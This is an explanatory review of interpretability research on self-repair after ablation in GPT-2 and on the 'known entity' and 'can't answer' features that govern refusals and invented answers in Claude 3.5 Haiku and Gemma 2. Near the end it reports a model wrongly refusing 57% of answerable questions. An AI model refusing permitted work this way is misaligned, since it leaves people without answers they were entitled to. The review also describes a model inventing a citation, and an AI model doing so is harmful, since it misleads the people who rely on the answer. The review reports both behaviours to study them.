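Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This is larger than the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues found, but still small for the loss of the three most important heads. The combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

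The researchers then removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their normal values. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups helps preserve the correct answer. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other heads also reacted. The negative name movers, for example, would have had a weaker prediction of "Mary" to suppress.

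The backups have a combined effect of 0.57 in the intact model, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Their contribution also grew at each step as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. In the toy model, by contrast, the spare part switches on fully at the slightest change in w.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues compared the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method did no better than chance at finding the same backups. So these heads compensate for the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than for damage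 in general.

The method's results on other tasks were weaker. Gong and colleagues tested it on induction heads in eight other models. In all eight, the heads it selected accounted for more of the model's response to ablation than random heads did, but they accounted for more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. Rushing and Nanda had informally observed that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, so backups as clear as GPT-2's may be unusual.

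Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent backups are counterweights that respond to the first component's signal all the time. On their account, self-repair is not a reaction to damage, and ablation only reveals the existing response by removing the signal.

Removing a component completely doesn't show whether its backup switches on or responds gradually, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference in the answer. They set these neurons to values between their normal activity on a true statement and on a matching false one, and measured the contribution of later components to the correct answer at each value.

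Of 81 later components, mostly individual neurons, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal. As the signal weakened, the contributions of 52 of them rose, as expected of counterweights, and those of the other 16 fell. A straight line fitted to each component at three values of the signal predicted its response at two further values with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

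The straight lines are good evidence against a switch that turns on only after a failure, but they don't show that every counterweight was lowering the answer before the ablation. Suppose the toy model's spare part filled whatever gap the first component left, so that its contribution was f = u − w. With u = 4, it would add 0 when w is 4, 2 when w is 2, and 4 when w is 0. Its contribution would rise by one unit for each unit that w fell, as it does under erasure. Ahmad and colleagues would call both the gap-filler and the eraser counterweights, although only the eraser lowers the output in the intact model.

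Self-repair seems to come both from components that opposed the correct answer in the intact model and from components that didn't. In Gemma-2-9B, one opposing component contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the intact model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Other components contributed almost nothing in the intact model. GPT-2's backup name movers together already supported "Mary" before anyone removed the name movers, so their part in the recovery can't be explained simply as an end to opposition.

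## How much of self-repair is suppression being released

The amount of self-repair in a model doesn't show how much suppression it contains, because later components can make up for a removed one without having opposed it. Separating the two requires a measure that covers both. Rushing and Nanda take the change in the correct token's logit and subtract the change in the ablated head's own direct effect:

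self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In ordinary text, they found that repair was usually partial but sometimes exceeded what the head had supplied. If the logit in the example rose by 0.1 after the ablation, self-repair would be 0.6, compared with the head's 0.5.

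The restored 0.3 could have several causes. A later component that had been lowering the token's logit might lower it less, which is released suppression. A backup head might raise the logit more. Or the final normalisation might scale up the remaining components' outputs, in which case no component was inhibiting another.

### Negative heads with less to suppress

Without the name movers' prediction of "Mary", the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress in the name-completion task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the recovery this explains. For each later attention head, they recorded its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the total change:

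share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

The sum runs over all the later heads. Here is the calculation for three heads, with invented numbers:

| Later head | Before (x) | After (y) | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 | 70% |
| Another head | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −10% |
| Total | | | +2.0 | 100% |

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of self-repair. That is a large share for two heads, but the calculation covers only one task and leaves out MLP layers and normalisation. The total is also net, so heads that made the loss worse reduce it and raise the other heads' shares. If the third head in the example had not changed, the negative head's share would be 36% instead of 40%.

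McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the negative heads' preference for "Mary" nearly disappears without the name movers' signal. Releasing suppression alone can only bring a head's effect up to zero, but L10H7's effect on the logit difference became positive in Wang and colleagues' original experiment. The head may have been lowering "John" more than "Mary", which would increase the difference without raising "Mary".

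Ahmad and colleagues found an even larger role for L10H7. They gradually replaced the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, with the signal from a prompt in which the names had swapped places, then estimated how strongly each of ten later heads in the circuit responded. L10H7 counteracted the change most strongly, with a response seven times the next largest and about two thirds of the ten combined.

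That share isn't directly comparable with the 39%. Ahmad and colleagues changed the name movers' signal instead of removing it, and they included each head's effects through later components, so adding up the responses counts some effects twice. Still, both results suggest that released suppression is a major part of the recovery in this task.

### Removing one of the suppressors

Suppression can also increase after an ablation. L11H10 comes after L10H7, so it normally receives a prediction that L10H7 has already weakened. Removing L10H7 makes the prediction of "Mary" stronger when it reaches L11H10, which then lowers it more.

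This explains a pattern in Wang and colleagues' results for the isolated circuit. Removing L11H10 alone hardly changed the logit difference, but removing it when L10H7 was already gone raised the difference from 3.27 to 4.07. Only L11H10 can react to the other head's removal, even though the two seem to back each other up, because information never flows from layer 11 back to layer 10. Removing L11H10 alone has little effect because L10H7 has already done most of the suppression.

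McDougall and colleagues found the same relationship in ordinary web text. They blocked L10H7's influence on all later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. L11H10 then responded as if L10H7 had not acted, so the model suppressed some tokens twice. Leaving the connection between the two heads intact cut the increase in loss by about half but, to the researchers' surprise, hardly changed the KL divergence.

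L10H7 also reduces L11H10's response to changes in the name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues let L10H7 respond, it compensated for most of the change, and L11H10's response was small and irregular. When they set L10H7's output along with the name movers', L11H10's response was linear and nearly four times as strong.

### How backup heads differ

When the name movers copy "Mary", negative heads attend to that name more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the name movers therefore reduces the suppression and increases the backup heads' copying, and both changes help the right answer, "Mary".

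McDougall and colleagues found this difference in the model's weights. For 141 names, they calculated how a name mover's output for one name would change a later head's attention to each of the names. They then ranked the copied name among the 141. It tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

The recovery in backup heads is therefore also a release from inhibition, in the broad sense that one component's activity lowers another's. But the name movers inhibit a second source of support for "Mary" rather than the logit of "Mary" itself, so this part of self-repair doesn't count as released suppression.

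The name movers hold the backup heads back mainly through some part of their output other than the prediction of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues could not identify that part. When they removed the part of the earlier heads' output along the unembedding direction of "Mary" from what later heads used to compute their queries, most backup heads' contributions to the answer changed very little. In another test, adding more of L9H9's full output made the backups attend less to "Mary", but adding only the part along the unembedding direction did not consistently have this effect.

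Other models may divide these roles differently. In one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that, like L10H7, opposed the correct name less after an ablation. Before the ablation, however, this head attended equally to both names.

### Normalisation raises the remaining logits

In Pythia-1B, each attention layer runs in parallel with the MLP layer beside it, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. No later head or neuron could compensate when such a head is ablated, yet Rushing and Nanda still measured self-repair.

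Let S be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and S′ its smaller value after an ablation shrinks the stream. For a head with nothing after it but normalisation, the change in the logit is:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale restores 0.19.

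The stream tends to shrink because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when both favour the correct token. Rushing and Nanda tested this with L11H2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where this head contributed most, S fell on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

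Across models, they estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because many of the raw percentages were extreme, so they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example where later changes restore 0.3 of a lost 0.5, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

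Normalisation can't explain all of the recovery. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the normalising numbers fixed, GPT-2's known backup heads still grew in importance by about 80% as much as usual.

In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes in the three neurons they checked. Some of those neurons switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, which normalisation can't cause because it multiplies each contribution by a positive number. But these experiments replaced a signal with its opposite, which often made the stream larger, while deleting a component tends to shrink it. The 4.5% therefore doesn't contradict the larger estimate for ablation.

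Another way to avoid the problem is to remove normalisation from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models, which raised the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, by 0.03. In these models a component's calculated direct effect is exact, and self-repair could come only from other components.

### Neurons that stop erasing

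MLP neurons also release suppression, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In their example of erasure, an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x.

This happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drives both, the subtraction continues after the ablation and the logit falls by the full x. Two opposite contributions in an intact model therefore don't establish erasure.

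Rushing and Nanda looked for anti-erasure in Pythia-160M by ablating L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer. They took the tokens where that layer compensated most and, for each one, picked the neuron that helped most. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterward. The layer as a whole almost always supported the correct token, so this suppression would not have shown up in measurements of whole layers.

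A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. Researchers ablated L30H8 in Llama-7B and looked at the cases where the head mattered most. In more than 40% of them, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. The most helpful neurons differed from one prompt to the next. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

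Not all of this compensation is anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, only the most helpful neuron had a negative effect on average before the ablation. About 40% of the neurons in the last layers of the models tested also changed slightly, some helping and some hurting. These small changes largely cancelled, so the contributions of the most helpful neurons can add up to more than the total repair.

The figures for the different sources can't be added together either, because the 39% is a share of the net change in attention heads on one task, and the 30% is a capped fraction of a head's direct effect on general text. Nobody seems to have measured what share of all the self-repair in one model comes from released suppression.

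### Cancellation that has no particular target

Some erasure may be less selective than it looks. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other, and suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) later traced most of this cancellation to a property of the neurons in many recent models.

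Each neuron in these models takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through an activation function, which acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. The usual activation functions dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a closed gate multiplies the other reading by a small negative number. A neuron that adds to the direction it reads when its gate is open therefore subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed.

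Most gates are closed at any given token, and between 53% and 91% of neurons in the middle layers of the ten gated models tested were of this kind. Together, these neurons shrink whatever the layer reads. On average, the next MLP layer cancelled 15% to 46% of a direction in the residual stream, though it amplified some directions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether this targets the previous layer's output by comparing it with the same layer's output at a different token. The next MLP layer reduced the output from the other token even more. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the dip below zero. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but ended at −0.170 after the same training with the dip left in place.

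Removing the dip raised that model's loss by 0.165. But training small models without the dip from the start made no clear difference to their loss, and these models had only about a third of the usual damping. The general cancellation may therefore be unnecessary for good predictions, even if a model trained with it comes to depend on it.

If a layer subtracts part of almost everything it reads, ablating an earlier component should also end the subtraction of that component's output. Some of the resulting recovery would look like anti-erasure, even though no neuron is specific to that component or token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLP layers in Pythia-160M and GPT-2, which have no gated neurons, also write against part of the previous layer's output. In models without gates, this cancellation comes from active neurons that write against the directions they read. General cancellation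 could therefore contribute to self-repair in those models too.

### Why models repair themselves

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. They became more cautious because the normalisation effect results from the model's arithmetic and the way researchers ablate it. Ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and the model isn't trained to respond sensibly in such a state. Some self-repair may be a by-product of these states.

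The gradual responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because they occurred while the earlier neuron's value stayed within its normal range. That value could still have been unnatural in combination with the rest of the original prompt.

They also found that the strength of the response could be partly predicted from the weights. Later components responded more strongly when the directions they read were closely aligned with the direction the earlier neuron wrote (a rank correlation of 0.73 across 81 components). The ablation therefore revealed links between components that were already part of the trained model.

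Another explanation is that self-repair protects the model from damage, and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) may offer some support. During fine-tuning on the name-completion task, self-repair of the name mover L9H9 increased steadily before shifting more abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads might be responsible, but does not test this. Fine-tuning also strengthened the circuit, and removing a stronger head leaves a larger loss to repair. The amount of repair could therefore grow even if later heads restored the same fraction of the loss.

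Released suppression also does little to protect the model from damage. In the anti-erasure example, the two components together contribute 0.3x before the damage and nothing after it. Without the later component, the contribution would be x before the damage and still nothing after it. Erasure makes the drop smaller only by lowering the starting point, so the damaged model is no better off. Backup heads, by contrast, leave the damaged model with more support for the right answer.

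The iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects the remaining error in a draft prediction, explains both kinds of repair without assuming that either serves as protection. Part of the evidence comes from what Rushing and Nanda call self-repressing heads. They added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell, and fell further when they added three or five times the output. They suggest that such heads write a signal that their task no longer needs doing.

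A copy-suppressing head should show self-repression even without a signal that the task is complete. Its output lowers the prediction of "love", so adding that output to its input leaves it less to suppress. Self-repression therefore shows that a head responds to its own output, but not that it tracks whether a task is complete. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose effect grows in the same test, and some heads that seemed to do both.

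Iterative inference explains the negative heads and the backup heads better than it explains more specialised heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Most plausibly, self-repair has several causes, and released suppression is mostly a side effect of components behaving as they do in the intact model.

### What this means for ablation studies

Self-repair makes a small drop after an ablation hard to interpret. The component may be unimportant, a backup may have replaced it, or a later component may have been cancelling most of its output. Rushing and Nanda point out that it isn't clear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be.

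They are less worried about studies that only need to identify which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when their effects are underestimated by a moderate fraction. The risk is greater for borderline components and for tasks where repair is nearly complete.

Negative heads are also easy to miss because some methods select only components that support the right answer. Even a method that also selects components that oppose it could miss L11H10, because removing that head alone has so little effect while L10H7 is present.

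Gong and colleagues proved that the problem can be unavoidable if researchers examine components one at a time in the intact model. They constructed a case in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either one has no effect. Researchers can tell the two apart only by removing the main component. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

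Their method of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers also improved their description of the circuit. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. When they added the ablation method's eight top-ranked heads to the circuit, the gap between the two drops shrank from 0.47 to 0.24.

Removing components together can also do less damage than the sum of removing each one separately. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of three neighbouring layers together did only 15% to 33% as much damage as the three separate removals combined. For layers spaced further apart, the figure was 96% to 103%. If the layers were backups for one another, removing them together would do more damage than the sum. The neighbouring layers may work as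 a unit, so that losing one disrupts the others' output, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The kind of ablation also matters. For two of GPT-2's name movers, Ahmad and colleagues calculated whether mean ablation would put the head's output between its normal outputs on a pair of prompts with the names swapped. The ablated output fell outside that range on 40% of pairs for L9H6, but only 8% for L9H9. Mean ablation can therefore be a mild change for one head and an extreme one for another, which makes their measured importance hard to compare.

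Rushing and Nanda recommend holding normalisation fixed, using path patching to change only selected connections, or avoiding zero ablation. Later heads and neurons can still react when normalisation is held fixed, so researchers must also hold those outputs at their original values to measure what a component contributes in the intact model. If later heads and neurons are left free to react, the experiment measures how well the model performs without the component.

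## Known-entity features and the default "can't answer" response

Inhibition can also affect whether a model answers a question at all. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model more likely to decline to answer. Conversation with a user activates these features, and features for familiar people and topics weaken them or turn them off. This is a default circuit, meaning that its response is active across a whole class of contexts unless something inhibits it.

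In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit by asking Haiku two questions and requesting one-word answers. They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku doesn't recognise the second name. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan, but for Batkin it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

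### What an attribution graph is

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected one another, and the output, while a model processed one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. In outline, the researchers:

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, using features in place of neurons. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt through this replacement model. They keep the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
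3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the later features and the output.
4. Discard the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.

A negative connection in the graph means that one feature inhibits another. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing the same features in Haiku itself. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

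### Batkin and Jordan

In the Batkin graph, features for sports push Haiku to name a sport. A parallel pathway pushes it to decline:

1. Some features respond broadly to dialogue between a human and the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in conversation. They activate a group of "can't answer" features, which are normally active when the Assistant questions a premise or lacks the information it needs.
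2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features.
3. The "unknown name" features activate the "can't answer" features further.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sports features, and Haiku begins its apology.

Like the Batkin question, the Jordan question is in dialogue format and contains a name. But features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and they also weaken the refusal by inhibiting the "unknown name" features. Every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or less active in the Jordan prompt than in the Batkin prompt.

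Lindsey and colleagues call the refusal a default because the dialogue format alone supplies input to the "can't answer" features. They also consider the "unknown name" features active by default, since these seem to activate for any name unless recognition of the name inhibits them. They infer both defaults from a few graphs and did not measure them over a large sample of conversations.

When the researchers activated the known-answer and known-entity features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", instead of "Basketball".

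Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse, possibly because the known-answer features were still active and inhibiting the refusal. To get interesting effects, the researchers also had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to their normal activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

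The interventions are also a weaker check on the links between features than they might seem. The method holds features in the earlier layers at values calculated from the graph, so any changes in those layers must agree with the graph. Changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence, because the method doesn't calculate them from the graph.

### The false citation for Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues also used the circuit to explain a mistake. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Haiku wrote that it could not confidently name a paper.

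None of the known-answer features from the earlier examples were active in the Batson prompt. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and Haiku invented an answer. Activating them more strongly increased the effect.

In the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually refused. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to prevent a refusal, even though Haiku could not name one of his papers.

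Once the model no longer refused, its wrong answer was a plausible guess, since Karpathy and the paper are both associated with deep learning. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that mistakes of this kind are hard to train away. In one experiment, researchers trained models to refuse 1,000 questions where the models' false answers had no real association with the subject. The models then refused only 28% of questions where their false answers drew on real associations.

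### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues built on an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). In it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 that distinguish things a model knows about from things it doesn't. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

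They then examined the residual stream at the last token of each entity's name, using sparse autoencoders. For every feature, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active and the share of unknown entities on which it was active. The difference is the feature's separation score:

known-entity score = share of known entities − share of unknown entities

The unknown-entity score is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find features that work for more than one type of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. For example, a hypothetical feature whose lowest score is 0.5 would rank above one that scores 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

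The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two Gemma models, the top known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The top unknown-entity feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active on these songs more often, and the known-entity features less often.

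To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It refused some of them without any intervention. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream made it refuse almost all of them, while adding the known-entity feature's direction reduced refusals only slightly. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

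These features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather information about an entity at the last token of its name, and later heads such as L18H5 and L20H3 carry the relevant facts to the end of the prompt. The later heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the entity even when it was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

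This resembles how S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. In Gemma, lower attention to the entity means the later heads carry less information about it. That could weaken the support for any particular answer, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why the model refuses.

Recognising an entity also isn't the same as knowing the answer to a question about it, as the Karpathy case illustrates. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for signs that a chat model was about to make a mistake. They found a feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, whose activity just before the answer could identify the incorrect one in a pair of correct and incorrect answers about 73% of the time. The feature is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

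### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both studies found one set of features for familiar entities and another for unfamiliar ones, with opposite effects on refusal. But the strongest effects came from different features:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raising known-entity features | Can turn a refusal into an invented answer | Reduces refusals slightly |
| Raising unknown-entity or unknown-name features | Not enough for a refusal about Michael Jordan | Causes almost total refusal on unknown entities |
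| What known-entity features inhibit | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" features | Not established |
| What unknown-entity features inhibit | Not established | Attention from heads that fetch facts |

The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Lindsey and colleagues activated the "unknown name" features while Haiku was processing a famous name, so its known-entity features could still oppose a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusal on unknown entities, where there was less opposition to a refusal. But the choice of questions can't explain all of the difference, because Ferrando and colleagues also give an example where the same intervention made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

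Gemma also refused less often to begin with, which limited how far its refusal rate could fall. In a later test, the same chat model declined only about a third of questions about unknown entities, so raising the known-entity feature could have lowered the rate by about 33 percentage points at most. Raising the unknown-entity feature could have increased it by up to twice as much.

A single model could have both kinds of inhibition, where recognising a name inhibits refusal and failing to recognise one inhibits the retrieval of facts. The Haiku graphs couldn't have shown the second kind because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Ferrando and colleagues did not trace connections between features, so they could have missed a "can't answer" feature that the known-entity feature inhibits.

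### Do models use these features at their normal strength?

Ferrando and colleagues added directions to the residual stream at about twice the stream's size. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the same two features at their normal values affect refusals.

Che and Li first repeated the original intervention on 400 new questions about unknown entities. The share that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. They used a language model to judge the responses, and it counted even hesitant answers as answers. Under the original study's scoring method, which looks for typical refusal phrases, the share would have risen to 92%.

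They then set the unknown-entity feature to fixed values at the entity's last token. Its value on the unedited prompts was typically about 5 and never more than 32, while the original intervention pushed it to about 118. On another 400 questions, the results were:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (high but normal) | 38.5% |
| About 117 (far above normal) | 49.0% |

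The increase of 1.5 percentage points at the normal value was too small to distinguish from chance. In a control experiment, moving a separate refusal direction within its normal range raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect.

Che and Li also matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 similar ones about unknown entities. Gemma declined the second group 27.7 percentage points more often. They copied each feature's value from one question in a pair to the other and measured how much of that gap the change reproduced or removed:

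| Feature | Gap reproduced by giving known entities the "unknown" value | Gap removed by giving unknown entities the "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |

None of these effects was clearly different from zero. If this known-entity feature were the main thing suppressing refusals, lowering it to its value for an unknown entity should cause the model to refuse. Lowering it reproduced only 5% of the gap, or about 1.4 percentage points.

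This is strong evidence that neither feature plays a large role by itself in Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't rule out a circuit in which many features contribute. Che and Li also tested the average difference between known and unknown entities in the whole residual stream, which captures more than one feature can. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the "unknown" value along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap, while giving unknown entities the "known" value removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Information about familiarity can therefore affect refusals at normal strength, though how it does so seems to differ between the models. Che and Li add that self-repair may have hidden some of the effect in cases where these changes did little.

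The published experiments don't include the same test on Haiku, and it would be useful because Lindsey and colleagues needed high strengths. However, their account has the advantage of resting on groups of features and on connections traced at the features' normal activity.

Tests by other researchers show a similar gap between detecting an unfamiliar entity and acting on it. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for entity-recognition features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best feature separated known from unknown entities fairly well, but changing it did not help the model refuse at the right times. Ablating 200 features raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero.

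In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about real and fake entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to separate real entities from fake ones perfectly, yet Gemma made up answers about roughly 70% of the fake ones. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50-fold did not change how often the model refused. The test used only 50 entities of each kind, and many of the fake names sounded invented, so perfect separation may be easier here than in ordinary use.

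### Why have a default and an inhibitor?

A neuron can respond to a familiar name because the name activates specific features. "Michael Jordan" activates features for basketball and for Jordan himself, and training can connect these to a general "known entity" feature. The number of possible unfamiliar names is unlimited, and they have little in common except that the model has learned nothing about them.

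A neuron can't respond to a missing signal unless something else supplies a positive input. A default does exactly this. If the "can't answer" feature receives a constant input b, and recognition of strength k inhibits it with weight w, its activity is:

activity = max(0, b − wk)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 3 and w is 5, and that the feature must exceed 2 to outweigh the features that favour an answer:

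| Recognition (k) | "Can't answer" activity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Batkin) | 3 | Declines |
| 0.3 (Karpathy) | 1.5 | Answers |
| 1 (Jordan) | 0 | Answers |

The model doesn't need a list of unknown entities, because it can decline to answer about a name without recognizing it. The same arrangement could produce an "unknown name" feature that any name activates and recognition suppresses. The unknown-entity features in Gemma might also work this way, but Ferrando and colleagues did not trace what activates them.

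The table also shows the weakness of relying on recognition, which is only indirect evidence that the model has the answer. Even a partial signal can be enough to prevent the refusal. Raising the threshold for an answer would avoid some invented citations, but would also make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

Models can wrongly refuse many answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes results from HalluLens, a test of how often models invent facts. In one of its tasks, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of invented answers among the questions it attempted, but it wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions. Declining by default makes sense only if an invented answer is worse than a needless refusal.

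The argument also does not fully explain how training produces the circuit. Unfamiliar names sometimes carry positive evidence that they are unfamiliar, such as unusual spelling. Galeone and colleagues could distinguish fake from real entities with 83% accuracy using only the length of the name's embedding vector, before the model had done any computation. A model could learn to refuse partly from such clues, without a default.

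### What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text, the name of a sport is much more likely to come next than an apology, so guessing one reduces the loss. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, instead rewards saying that it can't answer when it lacks the information.

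Pretraining nevertheless seems to produce the features that recognise entities. Ferrando and colleagues found such features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, and the same directions affected refusals in the chat version. They concluded that fine-tuning had adapted an existing mechanism. Che and Li's results make this less certain, because a strong push along a direction can change refusals even if the chat model's refusals don't normally depend on that direction.

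Galeone and colleagues compared the base and chat versions more directly. They defined a direction in the residual stream that favours cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones, such as "The". Real entities were further along this direction than fake ones in the base model, but the order was reversed in the chat model. The direction barely changed between the two versions. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies the means to recognise entities and express uncertainty, and fine-tuning connects them. In this model, though, the connection was often too weak to prevent an invented answer.

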